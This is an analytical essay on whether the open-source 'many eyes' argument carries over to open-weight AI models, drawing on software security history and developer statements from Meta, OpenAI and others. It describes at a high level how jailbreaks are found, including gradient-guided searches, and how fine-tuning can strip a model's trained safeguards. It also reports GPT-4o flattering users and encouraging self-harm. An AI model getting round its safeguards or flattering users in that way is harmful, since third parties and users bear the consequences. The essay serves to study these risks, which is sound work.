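# The Many-Eyes Argument for Open Model Weights, Tested Against Safety Findings After Release

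## What is the many-eyes argument?

The many-eyes argument is the claim that flaws in a system are found and fixed faster when many people have access to it. It comes from open-source software, whose developers publish the source code (the human-readable instructions that make up a program) so that anyone can read, run and change it. People now use the same argument to support releasing open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Developers usually don't release the training data or training code for these models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner.

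*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists a "broader evaluator pool" among the benefits of open weights, meaning that regulators, civil society groups, researchers and companies building on the model can all examine it and may identify critical safety flaws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also says that a larger pool makes it more likely that someone will identify harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed".

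### Raymond's claim

The programmer Eric Raymond first presented the idea in a talk in May 1997, after watching Linus Torvalds run the development of Linux, a free operating system. Most large projects at the time used what Raymond called the cathedral style, in which a small group worked on the code for months and released it when it seemed ready. Torvalds released new versions constantly, in the early days sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers, an approach Raymond called the bazaar.

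In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Eric Raymond shortens the principle to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and names it Linus's law. *Bug shallowness in open-source, Macintosh software* explains that the metaphor is about digging. Bugs lie buried in a program, and a shallow one takes little time to dig out and fix.

In the formal version, Raymond wrote that given enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He was making two claims about almost every problem, that somebody will quickly work out what goes wrong and under which conditions, and that the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds objected to an earlier wording that combined the two. He pointed out that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands and repairs it, and he thought finding it was the harder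 part. Raymond accepted the correction and held that both parts tend to happen fast.

Raymond argued that adding testers helps a project, even though adding programmers often slows it down. *N* programmers who all need to talk to each other have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 channels to maintain, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Testers, in Raymond's account, don't need to talk to each other, because they report to a small core team and otherwise work in parallel. They also differ in equipment, habits and skill, so each of them tests a different part of the program.

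In a simplified model, each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of noticing a flaw, so the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand people have about a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and five thousand have about a 99% chance. The result depends on independence, because a thousand people who all run the same test are little more likely to find the flaw than one person is.

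The second promise, the obvious fix, requires more than a crowd, because the person who finds a bug and the developer also need the same readable description of the program. In a section added to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* in September 2000, Raymond (2002) observed that users who cannot see the source code tend to report surface symptoms. They leave out important background and seldom give a reliable way to reproduce the failure. A user who has read the code can report a boundary problem on a particular line, and a quick look at that line is often enough for the developer to fix it.

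### Weights are not source code

An AI model has no such description. Bengio and colleagues explain that today's general-purpose models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, called a weight. Nobody sets these weights by hand. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to use it carefully.

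Safety training comes afterwards, during post-training. The developer trains the model on examples of good behaviour, or has people rate its answers and then trains it to make highly rated answers more likely. The model learns refusals, which are explicit statements that it will not answer, for requests such as help with a weapon. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so there is no separate safety file to inspect.

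Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and training is only one kind. Developers also place filters around a model to block dangerous inputs and outputs. With a closed model, these filters stay on the company's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running an open-weight model can trivially switch them off. With enough further training, they can also undo the safeguards trained into the model.

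Suppose someone discovers a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have prevented. The finder can send the developer the input and the harmful answer. This is in one respect a better report than Raymond's ordinary users could give, because everyone who has downloaded the same weights can rerun the input and check, whereas a closed model may change from one day to the next. But the report still describes only a symptom. The developer cannot trace the flaw to a line of code or look up its cause in the weights, because the model's response to an input depends on a very large number of weights acting together.

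Researchers can use interpretability methods to trace a model's behaviour to internal mechanisms, but Bengio and colleagues note that these methods have seen little use in production systems. It is also unclear how training data gives rise to particular capabilities, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem. They add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. It seems quite possible that fixing a flaw in a neural network is harder than finding it, whereas Torvalds thought finding bugs was the bigger challenge.

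### Three levels of access

What outsiders can find depends on what they can do with the model.

Prompting is the most limited level of access. A person sends inputs and reads outputs, which security researchers call black-box access. Many flaws show up this way, including most that an ordinary user would meet. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes, results depend heavily on the techniques the evaluator uses. When the system is closed, a tester also sees only the combined behavior of the model and its filters, and cannot easily tell which of them blocked a request.

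Inspecting the internals means reading activations, the values that the units take on while the model processes an input, and gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Gradients indicate which small change to a prompt makes a harmful answer more likely, so researchers can search for jailbreaks with less guesswork. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that gradient-guided attacks are more efficient than black-box attacks and more reliable at exposing rare failures. Interpretability research also relies on activations.

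The most extensive test is fine-tuning, in which an outsider continues the model's training on data of their choosing. The outsider can then see whether the model's refusals hide harmful abilities and how much effort it takes to bring them out.

Open weights give anyone with sufficient hardware and skill all three levels of access. They usually do not come with the training data, documentation and internal test results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues coined the term "outside-the-box" access for access to these materials, without which an outsider can rarely trace a flaw to a decision made in training. For closed models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to prompting and dependent on the developer's discretion. However, some developers let customers fine-tune through a controlled interface, and government testing bodies in the United States and Britain have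 had deeper access to some models before release.

According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so a popular closed model has plenty of people prompting it. It may well have more eyes on it than an obscure open-weight model does for flaws that prompting alone can reveal. The distinctive advantage of open weights should therefore lie with flaws that take gradients, activations or retraining to find.

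### Six links

Computer security researchers treated Linus's law as conditional long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which extends the many-eyes idea from security to AI, cites the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's caution that open source increases security only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. For open-weight models, the argument needs six more specific steps: people have access to the model, look for flaws, find them, and report them; the developer fixes them; and users upgrade. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

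People who can download a model's weights may still be unable to study them, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues offer this as a reason why misuse of such models is likely to come from well-resourced actors, but university laboratories need the same resources to study them. Those who can examine a model for safety problems may also not do so. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but that figure doesn't show how many of the downloaders tested it for safety. In well-known cases, serious bugs remained in open-source software for years even though anyone could have read the code.

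The natural measure for the third link is time to first report, the number of days between a model's release and the first public report of a given flaw. Only outside findings count, meaning reports from people who neither built the model nor tested it for its developer before release. The number of such findings is hard to interpret, since a long list may result from close scrutiny or just from weak safeguards. Because the argument is about speed relative to closed development, a short time to first report supports it only if flaws in comparable closed models took longer to be reported.

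Reporting can fail on the researcher's side or the developer's. Software security has an established practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and the public later, so there is time to prepare a fix. Hall and colleagues find that AI is well behind software security in this practice. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to study vulnerabilities, and some developers have retaliated against researchers for their findings. These barriers probably affect research on closed models more, because researchers can lose their accounts. Open weights make it less risky to look for vulnerabilities, but they don't ensure that the developer has a channel for reports or anyone to read them.

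The comparison with Linux is weakest at the fifth link, repair, because a stranger who reported a flaw in Linux could often supply the fix too. An outsider can fine-tune a corrected copy of an open-weight model and publish it, which would count in the argument's favour if people switched to it. More often the developer has to make the repair, either in new weights for the same model or in a successor release, meaning the next model or version in the same family. The last link is uptake, in which users move from the flawed version to the repaired one.

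| Link | Result that would support the argument | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| People have access | Independent groups inspect and retrain models that they could otherwise only prompt | Most outsiders use a hosted copy, just as they would use a closed model |
| They look | Many groups test many releases for safety | Downloads are high and tests few, or a handful of famous releases draw nearly all the attention |
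| They find | First reports come sooner than for comparable closed models, or depend on internals or retraining | Reports come no sooner, and ordinary prompts would have sufficed |
| They report | The developer receives the finding in a form it can reproduce | Findings never reach the developer, or attackers learn of them first |
| The developer repairs | A corrected version or successor passes the test that the old one failed | No correction appears, or the successor has the same flaw |
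| Users upgrade | Most deployments soon run the corrected version | The flawed version stays in wide use |

### Exposure time

What people at risk care about is how long the flaw can hurt them. Exposure time is the time from a model's release until users are safe from a given flaw, and it is a sum:

exposure time = time to discovery + time to report + time to repair + time to uptake

The first term covers both looking and finding, and each later term starts when the previous one ends. Having more people looking affects only the first term directly.

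In an invented example, outsiders find a flaw in an open-weight model after 5 days and tell the developer 2 days later. A corrected version appears after another 120 days, and most users have switched to it 180 days after that, so the exposure time is 307 days. In a closed model, the same flaw goes unnoticed for 40 days, reporting it takes 5, and repairing it takes 10. The company then updates the model on its servers for everyone at once, so the exposure time is 55 days. The flaw was discovered eight times faster in the open model, but the exposure lasted more than five times as long. Even instant discovery would have reduced the open model's exposure time only to 302 days. Different numbers could reverse the result, and which numbers are realistic is an empirical question.

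The difference in the last term, at least, is real. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues similarly point out that corrections to open weights work only if the companies building on the model choose to adopt them.

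For some flaws, the last term may have no end. Linus's law rests on the assumption that whoever runs the software wants the bug fixed. Users of a model that gives wrong medical advice have good reason to upgrade, but someone who wants to use a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon will keep the old version. The people who need protection are then third parties, who can't protect themselves by upgrading. They remain exposed until the old model is too weak to be worth misusing or society has other defences.

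Fast discovery can even do harm if the finder publishes at once, because attackers then know of the flaw before a repair has been made and adopted. But a public warning also has some value before any repair exists, because a hospital or software company that learns of a weakness can add its own filter or pick another model. This helps only people who read the warning and want to act on it.

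## Did many eyes make open-source software more secure?

Open source has probably helped defenders find and fix software flaws, but the benefit is smaller and less reliable than Linus's law implies. Researchers have had more than two decades of bug databases and code histories to test the law against. Dangerous flaws have survived for years in open code, even in projects whose developers worked hard on security.

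### The case for opening the code

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, define a system's security by the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, and its exposure by the likelihood of a successful attack. (Exposure time is a different measure, of how long users stay unprotected.) Publishing the source code adds no vulnerabilities, so security is unchanged at first, but exposure rises because attackers can now read the code. They accept the added exposure and argue that openness improves security in the long run.

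Their main reason is that users of open code can find bugs and write patches themselves. If they send the patches to a central repository, everyone else can install them. Only the vendor can patch a closed program, and that may take months, or never happen if the vendor has gone out of business or dropped support. Users of open code can also hire any expert to review it, and programmers tend to be more careful when they know strangers will read their work.

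Supporters of open source also think that secrecy protects less than it seems to. When the code for Diebold's voting machines leaked, researchers found serious security holes in it. After parts of the Windows NT source code became public, the first attack based on them appeared within days. Even without a leak, attackers can take a finished program apart with standard tools. Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares secrecy to a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first intruder, but after that everyone knows where it is. Attackers can try a computer system repeatedly and tell each other what they learned, so hidden defences quickly become less effective.

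Hoepman and Jacobs also list objections. Defenders have to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. And publishing code doesn't guarantee that any qualified person will read it, although attackers surely will. Hoepman and Jacobs still conclude that the benefits outweigh a short period of higher exposure.

### Were open-source patches twice as fast?

The only statistic Hoepman and Jacobs use in their case is that evidence suggests developers release patches for open-source software almost twice as fast as for closed software. They cite Witten, Landwehr and Caloyannides (2001). That paper, *Does open source improve system security?*, is more cautious and concludes only "tentatively" that available source code should favour security.

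The figure may go back further, to a comparison by the website SecurityPortal. Its writers used the 1999 security advisories from Microsoft, Sun Microsystems and Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, to measure how long after a problem became generally known a patch was released. In a passage that Linux Today reprinted, they warned that too many factors were hard to quantify for the comparison to be scientific. When Slashdot's *Open Source == Faster bug fixes* drew attention to it in January 2000, one reader replied that the gap between Microsoft and Linux was not statistically significant. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the objection is plausible because the comparison covered only one year of advisories from three companies.

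Later comparisons of patching speed reached different results. In *Software Vulnerabilities*, Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005) studied several years of operating-system data and found open source "only marginally quicker" to release patches. Microsoft's *Security in Operation (3/4)* cites a 2004 study by the research firm Forrester, in which Microsoft took 25 days on average to release a patch and Red Hat, the fastest of four Linux suppliers, took 57.

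Red Hat objected to a comparison of this kind because it gave every flaw the same weight. Only eight of the flaws in one of its products were critical, and the company had fixed six of those within a day. The eight fixes still took eight days on average, so the other two must have averaged about a month. Both companies had products to sell and preferred the measure that made them look faster.

Even if the "twice as fast" figure were reliable, it would support only part of the many-eyes argument. All these comparisons measure from when a flaw is already known, so they leave out the time it takes to discover it. They also mostly measure how well a vendor's security team works, which may have little to do with how many outsiders read the code.

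Openness can also give attackers time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, point out that many open-source projects put security fixes in their public code before they ship them to users. An attacker who spots such a fix learns where the flaw is. Barth and colleagues tried this on the web browser Firefox, whose patch descriptions linked to bug reports. If the public couldn't open the linked report, the patch was probably about security. This method immediately identified security patches on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3's development.

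### Anderson's equivalence argument

In May 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He made this argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The argument is based on reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how a program's failure rate falls as they test it and remove bugs.

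Suppose each bug *i* has a small chance *Eᵢ* of causing a failure in any random test. The chance that nobody has noticed it after *t* tests is about e^(−*Eᵢt*). To get the chance that the next test fails, multiply each bug's failure rate by the chance that the bug is still there, and add up the results:

*E* = Σ *Eᵢ* e^(−*Eᵢt*) ≈ *K*/*t*

*K* is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. Progress is slow because testers find the obvious bugs early and are left with rarer and rarer ones. If bugs are more numerous in proportion to their rarity, with ten times as many at a tenth of the failure rate, the remaining bugs' combined failure rate after an amount of testing *t* is *K*/*t*. A program then needs ten times as much testing to fail a tenth as often.

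Now suppose the vendor hides the source code and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders had already done their *t* tests with the code in front of them, hiding it would simply slow attackers down, and the chance that an attacker's next test succeeds would fall to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the defenders also worked without the code, their *t* tests achieved only as much as *t*/λ tests with it. They left more bugs behind, and this exactly offsets the attackers' difficulty:

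(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

For example, suppose λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of open testing would make a program reliable enough to fail once in 10,000 hours. Without the code, 10,000 hours of testing are equivalent to only 2,000 hours of open testing, so an attacker who had the code could expect to find a hole in 2,000 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the code either, so finding one takes five times as long, or 10,000 hours.

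Anderson did not think that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. His argument assumes many independent bugs, random testing, and developers who fix bugs as soon as anyone finds them. It also assumes that λ is the same for both sides and that the programs being compared had the same initial quality and the same amount of testing. Openness can benefit one side more than the other only if at least one of these assumptions is wrong in a way that helps that side.

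| Assumption | Openness helps defenders if | Openness helps attackers if |
|---|---|---|
| Source code speeds up both sides equally | Attackers have good tools for studying closed programs anyway | Attackers use the code to pick out new sections, where most bugs are |
| The code starts at the same quality | Programmers take more care because others will read their work | The project accepts help from anyone and checks it poorly |
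| Defenders do the same amount of useful testing | Users of open programs report problems more often and more precisely | Volunteers skip boring parts that a hostile government would study |
| Developers fix bugs as soon as somebody finds them | Users can patch the program when the vendor is slow | Everyone can see a flaw that most users have not yet patched |
| Bugs are independent | Researchers publish a method that removes a whole class of bugs | One published attack leads to many similar ones |

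The fourth assumption was clearly false when Anderson wrote. He cites a study of IBM mainframes showing that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. He also notes that many customers sensibly delay updates because a bad patch can stop a critical system. He thought such delays might be the main factor in network security, since most attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

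Independence can also fail badly. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders paid attention to. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. This could be read as a case for openness, because secrecy had let weak designs survive, or as a warning about what can happen when outsiders start to scrutinize a system only after it is widely used.

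Anderson also compared Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If users were equally good testers and the code equally good, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He inferred that Linux had better code, more effective testing, or both. The estimate is rough, and he notes that Windows may also have attracted more hostile attention, but it suggests that a small group of motivated testers can match a much larger group of ordinary users.

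More eyes may also not be enough when a program has many rare bugs, because an attacker needs to find only one. If a program has a million bugs and each would take about a billion hours of testing to trigger, testing will turn up some bug about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs only about that long to find a way in. A defender who spends a million hours will find around a thousand bugs, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the one that the attacker is using.

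### How long flaws survived

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested whether flaws in an open-source program run out. They traced every flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005 through fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They used the public record of code changes to work out when each flaw entered the code and when it was reported or repaired.

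Of the 140 vulnerabilities counted in the OpenBSD study, 87, or 62%, had been there since the first version studied. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these old flaws. The true figure must be higher, because some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended. It also excludes any time a flaw had spent in releases before the first version studied. These flaws were present even though OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit shortly before that version.

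There was also some evidence for the many-eyes argument. People reported 58 old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven statistical models to the data, and the only one that passed their tests implied that about two thirds of the old flaws had already been found. An earlier study by the security researcher Eric Rescorla had found no convincing decline in three of four operating systems, including the open-source FreeBSD and the closed Windows NT. Ozment and Schechter had more precise dates, but they couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so the drop in reports might mean that fewer flaws were left or that researchers had moved on to newer code.

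In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and confirmed that the system had become more secure with age. They also studied 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which had a shorter average lifetime than those in OpenBSD. They suggest that Firefox's much larger developer community may be one reason, as Linus's law would predict. But Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code. It also had test releases and a mature bug-tracking system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more people from that of better procedures. Because both programs are open source, it also doesn't show how closed software would have done.

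### Many eyes or many hands?

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found evidence against Linus's law in a 2009 paper on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used records of code changes to count how many developers had worked on each file. Millar (2022) reports in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* that files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times more likely to have a vulnerability than other files.

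I think this apparent refutation is better evidence about the effect of having many editors than about the effect of having many reviewers, because the study counted people who edited a file, not people who read or tested it.

Linus's law covers co-developers as well as testers, but it is a claim that they will find and fix problems quickly, not that they will introduce fewer. Files that many developers change also tend to be large, complicated and important, which would produce more flaws however many people worked on them. Researchers probably examine such files more closely too, so they find a larger share of the flaws. The result still undermines the looser idea that a big, busy community makes code safe.

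### Heartbleed and XZ

Publishing code doesn't guarantee either of Schneier's two conditions: that people study it and that developers fix bugs promptly. When the security expert Marcus Ranum released his first public firewall toolkit, more than 2,000 sites used it, but only ten people sent him feedback or patches. Hall and colleagues also mention the worry that those who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to help develop it.

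Heartbleed is the standard example of the first condition failing. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The code failed to check the length of a certain request, so anyone could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty version in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently in 2014, and OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, the day the public learned of it. The faulty code had been public for just over two years before the fix, which came about a week after Google reported the flaw.

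Attackers deliberately put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes how they began by contributing to the project, pressured its maintainer, and spent years earning enough trust to become maintainers themselves. The backdoor first appeared in a version released in late February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March after investigating why remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. Linux suppliers withdrew the affected versions within days, before the backdoor had reached most stable releases.

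| | Heartbleed | XZ backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Programming mistake | Deliberate sabotage |
| Time from release to public report | Just over two years | About five weeks |
| Who found it | Professional security researchers at two companies | One engineer looking into a slow login |
| Response | Fix on the day of the public report | Suppliers withdrew it within days |

Freund wasn't reviewing the code for security when he noticed the delay, so the shorter time for XZ doesn't prove that public review had improved. A more careful attacker might have avoided causing that delay. Anyone who read only the public repository would also have missed part of the backdoor, which the attackers had put only in the packaged release. Hoepman and Jacobs had listed a related objection to open source, that nobody can be sure the program they run matches the code that others have reviewed.

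Openness still helped once Freund became suspicious, because he could trace the delay to its source and publish the evidence for others to check. It had also helped the attackers, who could join because the project accepted contributions from strangers. In both cases developers fixed the flaw quickly, but finding it was harder, as Torvalds would have expected.

### Has AI moved the bottleneck?

AI tools could make the first of Schneier's conditions less of a constraint, because a program can read code that people find boring. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws. The systems were better at finding flaws than at repairing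 them.

People also have to check that the flaw is real and that the patch doesn't break anything, then release the patch and persuade users to install it. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, ended the project's cash rewards for bug reports after worthless submissions, many written with AI, had overloaded its small security team.

Hamer and colleagues found similar complaints among software users. In July 2025 they brought together 12 people from six US government agencies, who compared the output of security tools to a firehose. Participants said toolmakers have a perverse incentive to report too much, because a tool that raises many alarms looks valuable. One participant described vulnerabilities that were fixed several years after they were reported, with some patches arriving after support for the software had ended. Others said that leaving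 a vulnerability unfixed rarely interrupts daily work, so staff see little reason to hurry.

These are the impressions of a dozen people, and their complaints were about security tools in general rather than AI in particular. But they fit Anderson's model. If a tool makes bugs five times easier for everybody to find, attackers gain unless defenders speed up their repairs to match.

### What carries over to open weights

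Hoepman and Jacobs limited their argument to software for general-purpose computers. They excluded embedded systems, meaning computers built into other devices, because they are usually hard to patch. Downloaded weights seem closer to embedded systems, at least when the person running the model doesn't want to update it.

In Anderson's formula, testing lowers the failure rate only because developers remove the bugs that testers find. If a copy of a model never changes, testing by defenders does not reduce its flaws, while attackers keep the full speed advantage that access to the weights gives them. Defenders can still use what they learn to build better filters or a better successor, but that benefit depends on work done outside the released weights.

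The improvement in OpenBSD also depended on keeping old code. At the end of the study, 61% of the lines of code were unchanged since the first version, so a repair made in 1999 was usually still protecting users in 2005. A developer who trains a new base model replaces all the weights, so an old repair carries over only if the developer repeats the relevant safety training or tests for the old flaw again. However, people may find flaws in models sooner than they found the long-lived flaws in OpenBSD, since a jailbreak that works with ordinary prompts could turn up within hours.

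The software record justifies giving skilled outsiders access, especially if someone pays them to look and the developer acts on what they report, but it gives no reason to treat download counts as a measure of safety. Anderson's estimate for Windows and Linux suggests that an open-weight model with few users could get better scrutiny than a closed model with hundreds of millions, if those few are much better testers. He thought the most interesting test would be a program that had split into an open version and a closed one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be two similar models from the same developer, one with open weights and one without, that outsiders tested equally hard.

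## How have developers of open-weight models used the argument?

Meta made nearly every claim in Linus's law when it released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download for free, in July 2023. Meta (2023) wrote that opening access was safer because a generation of developers and researchers could stress test the models, "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community". Meta's own teams would learn from how other people used the models and would fix vulnerabilities. The company also started a programme for academic researchers and other initiatives to collect feedback.

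This covers five of the six links, all but uptake. Meta did not explain how companies already running a flawed copy would replace it. Meta planned to publish updated models, but it tied that plan to its own continuing work on safety training rather than to reports from the public.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" alongside a new generation of Llama models. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that open source should be significantly safer because the systems are more transparent and "can be widely scrutinized". He added that open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason.

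He made this claim about harm that the people running a system don't intend, which he thought included most of what people worry about, from AI's influence on billions of users to most of the catastrophes in science fiction. He had a different argument about deliberate misuse. TIME reported that he expected governments and large companies to use their greater computing power to keep less sophisticated bad actors in check, as long as everyone had access to similar generations of models.

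Limiting the claim to accidental faults makes it more plausible, because people who run a model usually want such faults fixed and so might adopt the fixes. Jailbreaks mostly matter for deliberate misuse, so they do not directly test what Zuckerberg said about scrutiny in 2024, but they are a fair test of the Llama 2 announcement, in which Meta set no such limit.

Zuckerberg's phrase "can be" only establishes that people have access. He based the rest of his argument on the history of software. That record is less favourable than he implied, as the long-lived flaws in OpenBSD show.

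### The 2026 essay

Meta's commitment to open weights then became less clear. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes a year in which the company mixed open and proprietary releases. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day.

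In the essay he used the software precedent again, in more detail. He wrote that open-source software in wide use has turned out to be safer against attack, since a larger number of people can spot its weaknesses and strengthen it, and users can move to the newest version without much trouble. Meta had left out that last step, uptake, in 2023.

However, the passage is about cybersecurity, and it describes people inspecting and upgrading ordinary software rather than models. Zuckerberg's example was Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which he said had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. The models were tools for repairing other systems. A model can be very good at finding holes in a web server and still have a jailbreak that nobody has noticed. The ease of upgrading software is also poor evidence that people will replace downloaded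 weights.

The passage is part of a larger argument about the balance of power. Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, saying that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they would use it to secure their systems.

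This argument depends on how many people can use a capable model and doesn't require anyone to inspect it. It could also work with closed models if several competing companies sold them cheaply. Zuckerberg himself planned to reach billions of people partly through free versions of Meta's own service.

He also made a separate claim about scrutiny and alignment, which he defined as making AI agents share their users' goals. He argued that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust, so if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. He seems too quick to treat adoption as proof of safety, because users can only withdraw their trust over flaws they can notice. Website operators, for example, kept relying on OpenSSL while Heartbleed lay undiscovered in it.

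For the most urgent risks, Zuckerberg proposed measures that did not rely on the public finding flaws. Companies would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training, so that engineers could secure critical infrastructure before the model's release. For biological weapons, he favoured tighter control of physical materials and faster development of treatments.

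### What other developers claimed

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it announced a red-teaming contest but made no general claim that open weights are safer because more people can examine them. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail, and the contest had a $500,000 prize fund to "help identify novel safety issues" (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the contest was for the smaller model. A panel from OpenAI and other laboratories would judge the entries, and OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of test cases based on the findings it could confirm.

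OpenAI promised less than Meta but was more specific about how the process would work. Its contest offered people prize money to look for flaws and a place to report them. OpenAI did not promise to use their findings to repair gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get around refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

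OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss-120b on tests it had done beforehand. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that even these versions stayed below the "High" capability level in its internal safety framework. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well. If those results are right, they support releasing the model even if no outsider ever finds a flaw in it.

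Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, and two colleagues signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, along with Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and more than 1,800 others. The signatories wrote that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Signing committed Mensch and his colleagues to that general principle, but it didn't commit Mistral to repairing anything. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models or deploy them badly, and said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release them. Bruce Schneier, who attaches conditions to Linus's law, signed too.

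Supporters other than model developers have drawn more directly on open-source software. Mozilla recalled in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that open source had made bugs easier to find and fix. *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, part of the AI Alliance industry group's guide to AI safety, lists finding and fixing bugs and vulnerabilities quickly among the benefits of openness.

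Among Chinese developers, Z.AI endorsed the idea of a broader pool of evaluators in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The evidence for DeepSeek and Alibaba is thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes both as mainly pursuing open weights and lists a belief in public scrutiny among the possible motives of open-weight developers, but it doesn't attribute that belief to either company. A developer may publish weights without accepting the many-eyes argument.

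| Statement | Links it asserts | Links it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 announcement, 2023 | Access, looking, finding, reporting, repair | Uptake |
| Mozilla joint statement, 2023 | Access and looking; independent research speeds up finding | Reporting, repair, uptake |
| Zuckerberg's letter, 2024 | Access, and the possibility of looking | Finding, reporting, repair, uptake |
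| OpenAI, gpt-oss announcement, 2025 | Access, looking, finding, reporting | Repair and uptake, neither of which OpenAI promised |
| Zuckerberg's essay on open-source systems, 2026 | Access, finding, repair, uptake | Looking and reporting |
| Zuckerberg's essay on personal agents, 2026 | Use and scrutiny by billions of people | That users can detect flaws, and that developers then repair them |

### Other reasons for openness

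Developers had several other reasons to publish weights, and most could be good reasons even if nobody ever tested a model for safety.

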